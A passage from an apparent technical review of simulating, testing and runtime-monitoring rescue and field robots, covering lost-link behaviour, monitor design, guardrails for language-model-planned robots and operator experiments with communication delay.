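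Link quality also depends on where the robot goes. *Closed-Loop Sionna-Isaac Sim Co-Simulation Framework* (2026) demonstrates a system that traces how radio waves reflect, bend and meet obstacles in a simulated building while a robot simulator moves the robots. Playing back a recording of a real link instead fails when communication affects movement, as Calvo-Fullana, Mox and colleagues (2021) point out in *ROS-NetSim*. If a robot turned right during the recording but turns left in the test, the recorded signal no longer matches its location.

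The robot and network simulators must therefore run together, although they handle time differently. A robot simulator advances in small equal steps, while a network simulator jumps from one event to the next, such as the arrival of a packet. ROS-NetSim divides time into short windows and synchronises the two simulators at each one. The robot simulator outputs the robots' positions and whether anything blocks the line between them. The network simulator then calculates which waiting packets should arrive and with how many errors. ROS-NetSim intercepts the packets at a layer below the robots' programs, so engineers can test those programs unchanged. A test bench that did the same for ROS 2 should also reproduce the backlog that Lee and colleagues measured after a ten-second outage.

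Packet delays are accurate only to the length of the window. With a 50-millisecond window, delays of 10 and 40 milliseconds look the same in the simulation. Shorter windows are more precise but need more computing. *SynchroSim* (2022) reports almost 30 per cent less packet loss with adjustable windows than with fixed ones in one case, when the robots were furthest apart with a clear line of sight. Engineers should therefore check whether a test result changes with the window before attributing it to the radio.

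In *5G-NetBotSim*, Golmohammadi, Garuda and colleagues (2026) connected a robot simulator to working 5G software and simulated the radio signals between the base station and the robots. In one test, a robot followed another at 2 metres, using position reports sent ten times a second. The follower's average error was 56 centimetres with a poor signal and 46 with a good one. The difference was largest in turns, where an old report puts the leader in the wrong place.

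The tests also covered two ways of driving a robot remotely. When the operator sent a destination, delays changed how long the robot took to respond but not where it was told to go. When the operator sent speeds, delays could change the robot's path, because a new command interrupted the old one at a different point. On a poor link, an operator can reduce this risk by sending destinations, if the robot can navigate on its own.

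Detailed network simulation used to be too slow for large numbers of tests. Zhang and colleagues report that one process of an established network simulator could keep pace with only 48 robots. Their own version simulates about a million robots, in many separate groups, on one graphics processor, at 83 per cent of the speed it reaches without a simulated network. To do this, they replaced one part of the procedure for granting transmission time with a fixed delay. They checked their delays against the established simulator, which would not reveal any error the two share. Golmohammadi and colleagues used two simulated robots on one computer. Both studies left tests over real radio to later work, and neither shows how well these tools would predict the link in a collapsed building.

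### When returning home is the danger

*Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) describes a piloted drone that inspects newly blasted tunnels too dangerous for people to enter. If the drone loses its communication link, nobody can fetch it, and it should not land where it is because its battery could catch fire and ignite methane or coal dust. The drone's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, therefore relies on the drone returning by itself.

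The first version recorded the pilot's commands and reversed them after a link loss. This takes the drone back along a route that was clear a few minutes earlier, but rocks may have fallen into the tunnel since then. Draughts, dust in the rotors or small errors in the motion sensors can also make the drone drift. A heading error of just 2 degrees puts it 1.7 metres off course after 50 metres. Reversing the commands can make the drift worse. If a draught pushed the drone left on the way in and the pilot steered right to compensate, the reversed command steers left, in the same direction as the draught.

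Ryan and colleagues therefore required the drone to locate itself by markers on the tunnel roof and to avoid obstacles. If it cannot find a way back, it must try to reach the nearest marker and hover there, then land if the link is still down when its permitted flight time ends. Staff must not add or move objects in the area during a flight.

Returning can also be dangerous above ground. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) describes drones that lost contact and flew towards an earlier take-off point, sometimes far away, because their owners had launched them before the drones had stored the new one. The paper relies on online discussions, so it cannot establish how common this is, but engineers can easily add the case to their tests. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a simple return could also cause collisions as airspace becomes more crowded.

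Simulation helped to improve the mine drone's design. In an early run, a logic error stopped the drone from reversing its commands at all, and the researchers corrected it. The drift they saw in simulation confirmed that the drone needed to locate itself on the way back. But the simulation did not yet include the obstacle avoidance, the roof markers or the fallback of hovering and landing. It also had no unexpected draughts or natural drift in the motion sensors.

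The same simulated test could also give a different result when run again. This makes a failure hard to diagnose, and an engineer who changes the software and then sees a pass cannot tell whether the change worked. Ryan and colleagues concluded that the simulations were useful for early design but might provide only limited assurance for a finished drone. Farrell and colleagues still list the need for stronger evidence for harsh underground conditions as an open problem for this drone.

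*Aloft*, a related test environment, simulates a drone inspecting a mine, possibly with people nearby. It injects a communications failure during the inspection, and the drone must notice the failure and return before its battery runs out. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) uses this environment to measure situation coverage. It defines 32 situations from five factors with two values each: whether the drone must turn a corner, whether an obstacle blocks its path, whether the route passes near a wall, whether the mine is lit and whether a person is present. The tool picks situations at random, so if all are equally likely, it needs about 130 runs on average to include every one.

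In total darkness, the drone turned a corner using its depth camera but then hit a bar. This matters because real mines are dark, while the simulation normally lights the whole mine.

The researchers also injected three faults to test whether their checkers would detect the results. They delayed the detection of people by three seconds, triggered a false collision warning every 20 seconds, and increased the distance at which the drone treats a waypoint as reached. The drone failed to slow down for a person in the first case and crashed in the other two, and the checkers reported all three breaches. None of these faults involved the link. Adding the link's state (up or lost) as a sixth factor would double the number of situations to 64, and the result would still depend on when the link failed, because losing contact halfway round a corner is harder for a drone to handle than losing it in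 an open space.

### What passing tests prove

Suppose a robot passes *n* independent simulated missions without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate that leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures is approximately:

*p* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 500 missions with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or six failures in 1,000 missions. If one of the 500 missions fails, the limit rises to about 0.95 per cent. If engineers then correct the software, they can't delete the failure and keep the other 499 passes, because those passes tested the old version.

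The rule applies only to missions drawn at random from the conditions it is meant to cover, so it does not apply to tests chosen for coverage, such as one run of each of the 32 mine situations. Those tests are good for finding faults, but the share that passes does not estimate the share of real missions that will succeed. Repeating one test 500 times with the same random numbers also adds no information.

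Random missions may include few of the events that matter. If the link fails in 1 per cent of missions, 500 runs contain only about five link failures. A robot that passes all five could still fail after up to 45 per cent of link losses. Cutting the link at a random moment in each of the 500 runs is better. If the robot passes them all, its failure rate after a link loss is at most 0.6 per cent. If the link fails in 1 per cent of real missions, the robot then fails after a link loss in at most 0.006 per cent of all missions. The 1 per cent figure has to come from records of real missions.

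These limits apply only to the conditions that were simulated. Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, note that developers prefer real-world experiments because simulators do not imitate the real world well enough. They also describe recording abnormal behaviour in the field and recreating it in simulation, which gradually adds conditions that nobody had thought to include.

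More runs cannot correct an error in the simulator. In the mine simulation by Ryan and colleagues, collision detection was switched off for the tunnel walls. A drone that flew through the rock could have completed 10,000 returns without a recorded wall collision, and the formula would have given a collision rate below 0.03 per cent.

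## Monitors that check the robot while it runs

No simulator includes everything a robot will meet in a real tunnel, but engineers can keep checking requirements while the robot works. A runtime monitor compares the robot's messages with a formal requirement, so it can detect breaches even when nobody modelled the events that caused them. Caldas and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks events as they occur, from offline monitoring, which checks a recording afterwards. Offline monitoring can help engineers explain an accident, but they need online monitoring to help prevent one.

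### From a formula to a state machine

Take the requirement that a robot must stand still within one second of receiving a stop order:

`always (stop_received → eventually[0,1] stopped)`

A tool can turn this formula into a monitor, which is a state machine with three states. The monitor starts in *idle*. If a stop order arrives while the robot is moving, the monitor switches to *waiting* and starts a timer. If the robot stops within one second, the monitor returns to *idle*. Otherwise it switches to *breached* and stays there. The monitor doesn't need another timer if a new order arrives during *waiting*, because a robot that stops in time for the first order also stops in time for the later one. It therefore stores only its current state and one timer value, however long the mission lasts.

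In *breached* the verdict is false, and nothing the robot does later can change it. In the other two states the verdict is "not yet known", because the robot may still ignore a later order. The verdict can become true only when the mission ends. By contrast, a single event makes "eventually *casualty_found*" true.

Monitors can never reach a verdict on some requirements during a mission. One example is "every request for help eventually receives an answer", with no time limit. A monitor can't report a violation, because an unanswered request may still be answered, and it can't confirm compliance, because the robot may ignore a later request. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) notes that any sufficiently expressive specification language contains properties that no monitor can check at runtime. In this example, setting a deadline for each answer solves the problem.

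*Monitoring ROS2* describes tools that turn FRET's formulas into C code with predictable timing, and then into a ROS 2 program that publishes any violation. The program runs its checks when new data arrives, so a monitor that received only heartbeats would run no checks while the link was lost. The engineer should therefore also send it regular messages from a clock on the robot.

### Reporting a breach or preventing it

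Some monitors only report problems, by raising an alarm or writing to a log, and a person or another program has to respond. An enforcing monitor sits between the program that issues a command and the one that carries it out, and it can block or replace the command. If a program requests a speed of 2 metres per second where the limit is 0.5, the monitor can pass on 0.5 instead. Huang, Erdogan and colleagues (2014) built ROSRV, an early enforcing monitor for ROS that needs no changes to the robot's other programs.

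A monitor that enforces a safety rule must act before the robot breaks it. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1.5 metres from a person who is standing still. If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot may travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. The monitor must therefore start braking when the robot is 2.7 metres from the person, while a monitor that only reports breaches can wait until 1.5 metres.

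*VIGIL* (2026), which presents a monitor for AI agents, cites Fred Schneider's classic result that a monitor that can only observe and halt a system can enforce only safety properties. These are requirements that some finite sequence of events can break, such as "never enter the closed area". Halting a robot keeps it out of the area but cannot make it find a casualty. Monitors that can replace commands can do more, but then the replacement commands need verification.

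### One lost heartbeat and one late one

Two correct monitors can reach different verdicts about the same robot. Consider a simpler rule than the lost-link formula discussed earlier, in which the robot may move only if a heartbeat from the operator's station has reached it in the last 2.5 seconds:

`always (moving → once[2.5] heartbeat_received)`

The station sends numbered heartbeats at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds, and each normally takes 0.1 seconds to arrive. The link loses heartbeat 3 and delivers heartbeat 4 at 4.9 seconds, 0.8 seconds late. Halfway through each second, the robot reports to the station the number of the latest heartbeat it has received and whether it is moving. Because of a software fault, the robot never stops.

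| Time | Event | Monitor on the robot | Monitor at the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 s | Station receives "moving, latest heartbeat 2" | No breach | No breach |
| 4.6 s | Station receives the same report again | Breach begins | Unknown since 4.5 s |
| 4.9 s | Heartbeat 4 reaches the robot | Breach ends | Unknown since 4.5 s |
| 5.6 s | Station receives "moving, latest heartbeat 5" | Breach from 4.6 to 4.9 s | Unknown from 4.5 to 5.5 s |

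The robot's monitor has the arrival times, 2.1 and 4.9 seconds, so it detects a gap of 2.8 seconds. The station's monitor has only the reports, which show that heartbeat 4 had not arrived by 4.5 seconds, but it might have arrived at 4.55, in time to prevent a breach.

A cruder monitor at the station might check only the station's own log, which shows a heartbeat sent every second, and wrongly report that the robot kept the rule. Another might report a breach whenever a message is missing, which would be wrong if the link had lost the message and the robot was behaving properly. If the robot later sends the two arrival times, the station can change "unknown" to "breach", but by then it is too late to intervene. Any monitor that has to stop the robot should therefore run on the robot.

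### Verdicts from incomplete evidence

A monitor's verdict can be unknown for two reasons. Later events may still decide it, or the monitor may lack evidence about earlier ones. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) presents a logic and algorithms that handle both. The monitor marks each gap in its evidence as unknown and checks whether the gap affects the verdict. Suppose a robot breaches a rule if it drives too fast or comes too close to a person. A report of excessive speed is enough to establish a breach, even if the distance report is missing. If the speed was acceptable, the verdict stays unknown until the distance report arrives.

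The monitor processes messages as they arrive, since waiting to put late ones back in order would delay some alarms. Basin and colleagues prove that filling a gap never overturns an earlier true or false verdict. They also show that the monitor eventually reports every breach if each message arrives after a finite delay. If a message never arrives, the verdict may stay unknown permanently. Their prototype processed hundreds to thousands of events per second, depending on the requirement. An inaccurate clock can still produce a wrong verdict, because the monitor relies on correct timestamps.

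Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove that some "unknown" verdicts are unavoidable. If messages can disappear and the evidence has to come from more than one robot, no monitor can always give a correct, definite answer on time. Suppose two robots must not both enter a weak stairwell. Robot A reports that it has entered, and nothing arrives from robot B. Either B stayed outside, or it went in and the link lost its report. The monitor has the same evidence in both cases, so if it must answer "breach" or "no breach" by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of them.

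Kekatos and colleagues use two mechanisms to limit unknown verdicts to the cases that need them. Each robot numbers its reports, so if 7 and 9 arrive, the monitor can detect that 8 is missing. This fails if the missing report was the robot's last, so each robot also sends a short summary at regular intervals with the highest number it has used. If the summary doesn't arrive, a timer at the monitor marks the robot as silent.

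The monitor also states the time up to which each verdict holds. For example, it reports "no breach up to 14:03:20" if that is the latest moment for which it has complete evidence from every robot. If one robot stops sending evidence, this time stops advancing. The verdict is still correct for the period it covers, but an operator who overlooks the time could assume the verdict is current.

The researchers tested this on a simulated surveillance swarm of four robots, with a language model planning the mission. They dropped a message in some runs and jammed a robot's radio in others. The swarm as a whole broke a rule in nine incidents. Monitors that each checked a single robot missed all nine, because no robot broke a rule by itself. A central monitor without numbering or the timer wrongly gave the all-clear in three. The full system gave no false all-clears, but it gave one without numbering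 and two without the timer.

In a separate comparison, reports and summaries took 364 bytes per robot in each interval, including 24 for the summary. Leaving out the summary cut traffic by less than 7 per cent and produced a false all-clear in 25 of 72 checks. With the summary there were no false all-clears, but the verdict was unknown in 26 of 69 checks. A team that needs a definite answer to continue would have spent much of those runs waiting. The guarantee also holds only if robots report their own actions correctly, so a robot with a faulty position sensor could enter the stairwell without reporting it.

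### Several robots and several clocks

When a requirement with a time limit, such as "within five seconds", covers several robots, someone has to decide whose clock to use. Koll and Abbas (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, avoid choosing one by assuming only that every clock stays within a known error ε of true time. If ε is 0.05 seconds, two clocks can differ by up to 0.1 seconds. So if robot A records leaving a doorway at 10.00 seconds and robot B records entering it at 10.06, B may have entered before A left. The monitor considers every order of events that the clock error allows and returns all the moments at which the formula might have been satisfied.

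Their implementation handled up to 50 robots or other devices, but it works offline, covers only part of the logic, and assumes that none of the devices fails. It also reports some moments that a more exact calculation would exclude. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) likewise gives less precise verdicts to save computing time, and its method can check some requirements online. Either approach could help investigators after a near miss between two drones, but a drone that has to avoid another one immediately would do better to rely on its own sensors.

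Robots can also leave a mission. A drone flying home with a low battery and a drone with a failed radio both stop sending messages, but the first leaves its area unsearched, while the second may still be searching. Kekatos and colleagues compared monitors that handle this silence differently in simulation. A monitor that treated silence as a planned departure gave 24 false all-clears. One that treated silent robots as still present left 27 checks undecided even though a departure had already settled them. Neither problem occurred when robots sent a numbered message before leaving.

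If a collapsing building destroys a relay that numbers the reports passing through it, the monitor may never detect that some reports are missing. The robots should number the reports themselves and keep copies until the monitor, not just the relay, has confirmed receiving them.

### Blocking commands in ROS 2

ROS 2 programs often use "actions" for jobs that take time, such as driving to a room. One program sends a goal to another, which accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result. The first program can also cancel the goal. These exchanges use five separate channels, so a monitor that checks each channel alone cannot match progress reports to goals.

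*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends an existing tool, ROSMonitoring, to follow each goal across all five. The tool generates a program that intercepts the messages and sends each one to a separate checker, which can use any specification language. If a new goal would break a rule, the monitor sends back a rejection, because deleting the request would leave the sender waiting. If the robot has already accepted the goal, the monitor has to cancel it, since suppressing the progress reports would hide the movement without stopping it.

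The researchers tried this on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. Separate software packages control the driving and the arm, and neither has the full state of the robot. Three rules connect them:

- The robot may start driving only if its arm is folded or in a safe carrying position.
- While it drives, it must reject new arm movements.
- While it drives, it must reject requests to open the gripper.

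Without the monitor, the robot released a box when it received a request to open the gripper after driving two metres. With the monitor, it rejected the request and kept carrying the box towards its destination.

Even with the three rules, the arm can still unfold while the robot is moving. Suppose the robot accepts an arm movement while standing still, and a request to drive arrives a moment later, before the arm has left its folded position. The drive request satisfies the first rule, and the second rule does not apply to the arm movement because it began before the drive. A fourth rule could reject driving requests while any arm movement is active.

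Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured how much time monitoring adds, using very short computing tasks in place of robot movements. Monitoring added about 5 milliseconds to each of the smallest tasks and 17 to each of the largest. With monitoring, a run of 400 tasks took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9. A half-minute drive would not slow down tenfold, but such a slowdown would be a problem for a robot that issues many brief commands.

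Every intercepted message waits for the checker's answer, and all the messages share one connection. An operator's cancellation could therefore wait behind a series of progress reports. The tests ran one task at a time, so they did not cover this case. The checker should also run on the robot, because if it were on the other side of a radio link, an outage would hold up even goals the robot set for itself.

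Earlier versions of ROSMonitoring have also worked with physical hardware. Farrell and colleagues describe a study of a robot arm for catching space debris. The study had 20 requirements, and the monitors detected faults that the researchers had injected. The physical tests also exposed hardware limitations that affected requirements the system had appeared to meet in simulation.

### Warning before the outcome

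An ordinary monitor reports a mission's failure when it happens. A monitor that also has a model of what the robot can do next may be able to report much earlier that failure has become certain. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) builds such a monitor from a model in CSP, the process language used in the mountain-rescue proof. The monitor first checks whether the latest event fits the model. If so, it examines every continuation the model allows. It returns true if all of them satisfy the requirement, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

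The researchers tested it on a simulated nuclear-store rover like the one described earlier, which must abort after an orange or red reading. After a red reading, the monitor reported that the rover could no longer complete its mission, two events before the rover aborted. In a normal mission, it reported full coverage of the inspection points as soon as the rover had visited the last one, eight events before the mission ended. In a disaster, early warning that a robot can't finish its mission could give an operator time to send a second robot to the remaining rooms.

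The predictions hold only while the robot follows the model. When the rover drove on after a red reading, which the model forbids, the monitor rejected the event but could not have predicted it. Likewise, the monitor cannot warn of a broken wheel or a failed sensor unless the model includes that failure.

In the rover tests, the monitor checked each event in about 1.8 milliseconds. Larger models took far longer. With an artificial model of 200 densely connected states, checking each event took about 0.7 seconds, after six and a half minutes of preparation. At that speed, the monitor would fall behind a robot that produced two events a second.

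### Distance from a person

In ARIAC, an industrial robotics competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, teams program simulated robots to collect parts for orders. In 2020 the robot was a gantry type. The scoring covered accuracy and speed but not distance from people, so a robot could hit a simulated worker and still get the highest score. Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, added a monitor for the minimum distance in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people:

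*d* = *k*ₕ(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *k*ᵣ*t*₁ + *B* + δ

Here *k*ₕ and *k*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot. The robot takes up to *t*₁ seconds to react to its sensors and *t*₂ to stop, *B* is the distance it covers while stopping, and δ is an extra margin. The researchers set *t*₁ to 1 second, *t*₂ to 1.5 seconds, *B* to 0 and δ to 2.6 metres. If the person walks at 1.2 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the minimum distance is 3 + 1 + 0 + 2.6 = 6.6 metres.

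The monitor checked the distance 100 times a second and logged an error when the robot was about to hit a worker, but it did not intervene. Because it read only positions and speeds, the organisers could have used it without access to the teams' code.

Some of the settings are questionable. The stopping distance of 0 does not match the stopping time, because a robot that brakes steadily from 1 metre per second over 1.5 seconds travels 0.75 metres. The formula also requires 2.6 metres even when nobody is moving, so a worker who walks up to a parked robot causes a breach. The large margin makes up for the missing braking distance here, but it would also trigger frequent alarms in a workshop where people load parts by hand.

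Real sensors can add more false alarms. At 100 checks a second, a sensor with one wrong reading in 100,000 would cause 3.6 false alarms an hour. If a real breach happened once every 160 working hours, there would be more than 500 false alarms for each real one, and people would probably start to ignore them. Requiring two wrong readings in a row would almost eliminate the false alarms if the errors were independent. But a single reflection might cause wrong readings for half a second, and waiting that long before each alarm would let the person and robot in the example come 1.1 metres closer.

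A monitor can also miss a real breach because it relies on sensor data. The ARIAC monitor got exact positions from the simulator, but a real robot's camera might not detect a medic in thick smoke. A monitor that uses the same camera as the robot's navigation will then miss the medic too. A separate sensor, such as a radar, makes this less likely.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to monitor situations that are hard to describe using positions and speeds. A neural network converts each camera image into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how close that list is to the lists for reference images. Engineers use calibration data to set the threshold for closeness. If that data came from clear air, they would have to recalibrate the monitor before relying on it in smoke.

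### A monitor with machine-checked proofs

A bug in the monitor's code can make it miss a breach or stop the robot unnecessarily. *LEANSAFEHRC* (Rashid, 2026) addresses this with a monitor written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs about the code. The proofs apply to the same definitions that run as the monitor, so nobody has to translate a verified model into a separate program.

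The monitor calculates one of four risk levels from the person's distance, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal. "Safe" lets the robot continue, "warning" slows it down, "danger" triggers a protective stop and "emergency" an emergency stop. Excessive speed raises "safe" to "warning", and excessive force raises it to "danger".

Rashid proved that the robot can continue without restriction only when the calculated risk is "safe", and that the monitor always chooses the mildest response its policy allows. Seven example situations gave the expected results. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors, and the paper gives no timing measurements.

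The proofs do not show that the distance limits are right or that the input is current. The monitor's input has no field for the age of a measurement, so if a distance sensor freezes at 4 metres, the monitor will keep calculating the risk from 4 metres while the person walks up to the robot. A program in front of the monitor could check the age of each reading and send the emergency signal when one is too old.

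The policy also allows an emergency stop at every risk level, which suits an assembly arm beside a worker. But stopping suddenly would be dangerous for a robot holding up a beam, a fixed-wing drone or the mine drone described earlier. For such robots, engineers have to define a separate safe response for each situation and make sure the robot can still carry it out. For example, a drone's monitor has to trigger the return flight while the battery still has enough charge to complete it.

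### Robots directed by language models

A language model can turn an instruction such as "check the rooms on the left" into a plan for a robot. The same instruction may produce different plans, and engineers cannot examine every plan in advance. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) argues that these models' internal reasoning is too opaque for formal verification before use, and proposes monitors as a safety layer around them.

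*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks each plan from a robot's language model before the robot carries it out. A designer writes general rules in English. A second language model, which never receives the user's instructions, applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes temporal-logic formulas. For example, if the rule is to keep away from people and the map shows someone in region 3, the formula might forbid the robot from going there. Conventional software then compares the plan with the formulas and replaces any plan that breaks one.

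RoboGuard stopped nearly all unsafe plans in simulation and on a physical wheeled robot, and it did not interfere with safe ones. The planner used GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. The researchers proved that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, but the second language model can still write the wrong formula. RoboGuard checks plans rather than movements, so the robot still needs a monitor for speed and distance as it drives.

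*ProbGuard* (2025) learns a probabilistic model of how an agent moves between situations, then uses it to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe and decide when to intervene. This can give an earlier warning than a rule that reacts only to an unsafe state, though the estimate may be poor in situations that were rare in the training data. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes checking each requested capability against a policy, monitoring its execution and rolling it back if necessary. A robot can often drive back to where it started, but it cannot undo the injury if it drops a load on someone, so the monitor has to block that action before it begins.

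## Experiments with human operators and co-workers

A monitor can stop a robot within milliseconds, but if it alerts a person instead, the outcome depends on how quickly and correctly that person reacts. Engineers cannot work this out from the robot's software, so they need experiments in which researchers change one condition, such as communication delay, keep the others the same and measure what people do.

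### How much delay people tolerate

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people drive a simulated robot along a set route with a joystick. The researchers delayed the control signal by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As the delay grew, people drove more slowly and strayed further from the ideal path. Speed and accuracy first fell by a statistically significant amount between delays of 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain signals associated with mental effort first changed significantly between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests that drivers were working harder before their driving got measurably worse.

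Neither the speed nor the brain signals changed significantly between delays of 400 and 500 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that people had reached their limit, and suggest 400 milliseconds as the maximum allowable delay. The evidence for a plateau is weak, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss of speed in this last step runs from −0.009 to 0.047, compared with 0.008 to 0.056 for the step from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Drivers may therefore have slowed down about as much in both steps. A plateau would also be an odd reason to permit 400 milliseconds, since driving had already got worse by 300.

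The threshold of 200 to 300 milliseconds partly reflects the number of participants. With ten people, a standard paired test detects an average change only if it is at least 0.7 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, compared with 0.3 times for 40 people. A larger study might find the first significant loss between 100 and 200 milliseconds even if people behaved the same way. The participants were 23 years old on average, and each delay was constant, unlike the delay on a real radio link. Chen and colleagues do not report the order in which people tried the delays, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

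A real robot also adds delays. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) lists command filtering, the robot's mechanical response and the video link as sources of delay, and describes how operators react to late feedback by overshooting, waiting or reversing their last movement. If engineers allowed 300 milliseconds for the network alone, the operator would experience a longer delay.

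How much delay people can tolerate depends heavily on the task. In *ExtremControl* (2026), people played table tennis through a humanoid robot. They returned 80 per cent of balls at the shortest delay but only 30 per cent at about 150 milliseconds, in ten trials each. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) tested a task that lets operators pause between commands. Three operators steered a guidewire, the thin wire that doctors thread through blood vessels. They reached the target in 53 of 54 attempts, and a robot malfunction caused the one failure. In the slowest condition, commands typically took about 390 milliseconds to arrive and video about 520. The operators' median time in that condition was 107 seconds, compared with 126 when they worked locally. The delay is unlikely to have made them faster, so the difference probably came from practice or chance.

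People can also adapt in ways that a fixed program may not. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) ran 180 simulated drives with an automatic lane-keeping program instead of a human driver. The program worked well up to a video delay of about 150 milliseconds, but by 225 milliseconds it seldom completed the course. Chen's human drivers slowed down instead, so their performance declined gradually. Engineers who test a remotely driven robot with a scripted operator may therefore find a sharp limit that human drivers would not have.

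Small delays may not matter in an easy task. In *Intuitive HRI Approach with Reliable and Resilient Wireless Communication for Rescue Robots*, Edlinger, Anschober and colleagues report that a rescue robot completed 12 to 13 rounds of a row of traffic cones in three minutes, with or without 100 milliseconds of extra delay and 10 per cent packet loss.

### Helping operators cope with delay

Much longer delays are normal in space. Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly*, tested a robot arm that picks up a metal block and fits it into a slot with 2 millimetres to spare. The operator watched through cameras and felt the contact forces through a handheld stylus. Each condition had 20 trials:

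| Force feedback | Round-trip delay | Block picked up | Block fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | none added | 85% | 40% |
| Yes | none added | 95% | 90% |
| Yes | 1 s | 95% | 90% |
| Yes | 2 s | 95% | 65% |

The success rate for fitting the block fell from 90 to 65 per cent with a 2-second delay, or from 18 of 20 trials to 13. If delay had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance in about 13 per cent of such experiments. Removing the force feedback reduced successes more, from 18 to 8, and a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

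One operator experienced with the arm carried out all 80 trials on the same day, so the results don't show how much operators differ. In a separate test, three people new to this kind of control needed between 35 and 98 minutes of training, which gives a hint of this variation.

Touch can also help people adapt to late video. In *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays*, Du, Vann and colleagues (2023) had 41 students move cubes past obstacles with a simulated robot arm, with the video delayed by 250 to 1,000 milliseconds. In one condition, a physics program at the operator's station simulated the forces immediately, so people felt the cube before they saw it move. They placed cubes faster and more accurately than when the touch feedback was late too. They were still slower than with no delay, but their accuracy was not significantly different. The differences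 from the late-touch conditions were only just significant. For one comparison with the no-delay condition, the paper gives a p-value of 0.043 in the text and 0.004 in a table.

Immediate touch feedback also made the delay seem shorter. One participant estimated a 750-millisecond delay at 100 milliseconds. This may make the work less frustrating, but an operator who believes the picture is nearly live may drive too close to someone. If the robot were moving at 1 metre per second, that participant would have misjudged its position by 65 centimetres. The simulated forces are also only predictions, so if a beam in a collapsed building is looser than in the simulation, the operator will feel a firm grip while the real beam slips.

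### Taking over from the robot

A person who supervises a robot has to decide when to step in as well as what to do. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The study used maps and software from the DARPA underground contest. The robot ran into problems such as getting stuck in a narrow passage or turning back into a tunnel it had already explored. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. Everyone watched the same recorded run until they intervened, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

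The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the other participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The robot explored more ground after help from the 11 intermediate or 5 experienced operators than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, where the robot had little trouble until near the end, it did better alone than with human help.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, the novices averaged 7.0, the experienced operators 6.8 and the intermediates 4.2. If a team let its most confident member take over, that person could easily be a novice.

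The evidence on expertise is weaker than the published p-values suggest. The analysis treats the 108 interventions as independent, but each person contributed four, and someone who steps in early in one tunnel probably does so in the next. There were also only five experienced operators, so one unusual person could shift the group's average considerably.

This experiment covers only part of the takeover problem, because the participants were never interrupted. They watched the robot continuously over a working link and had no other job. After a real outage, a supervisor may return to find the robot in a different room, with a picture several seconds old. To test this, researchers could cut the display without warning, let the robot keep moving and then restore the picture. They should measure the time to the first correct command, since a quick but wrong command could be worse than none.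 Before participants act, researchers should also ask them where they think the robot is.

Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help. All but two said they would give it, and those two had no preference. When asking, the robot could tell the supervisor what is wrong, which could shorten a takeover. But it can't ask for help if it has lost its link or doesn't recognise that it is going round in circles.

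### Sharing control during a search

In shared control, the operator and the robot's software both influence where the robot goes. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) describes a robot that drives towards a known destination by itself until the operator steers it elsewhere, perhaps to look behind an obstacle. The software then predicts a cone-shaped area where the operator probably wants to go and plans a new path through it. Once the operator is satisfied with the path, they can let go of the controls.

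Ten people aged 21 to 25 tried this shared control in a mock search, using a small wheeled robot to find three markers among foam boxes in a room about 5 metres square. Compared with driving by hand, shared control cut the time they spent steering from 130 to 52 seconds and kept the robot further from obstacles. The average search took 102 seconds instead of 132, but this difference was not statistically significant.

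Everyone drove by hand first, and the markers were in the same places in each condition, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The prediction software accounts for only a little of it. A much simpler version, which replanned the path whenever the operator steered, cut the steering time to 57 seconds. Both versions relied on a map of the room, which rescuers may not have after a building collapses.

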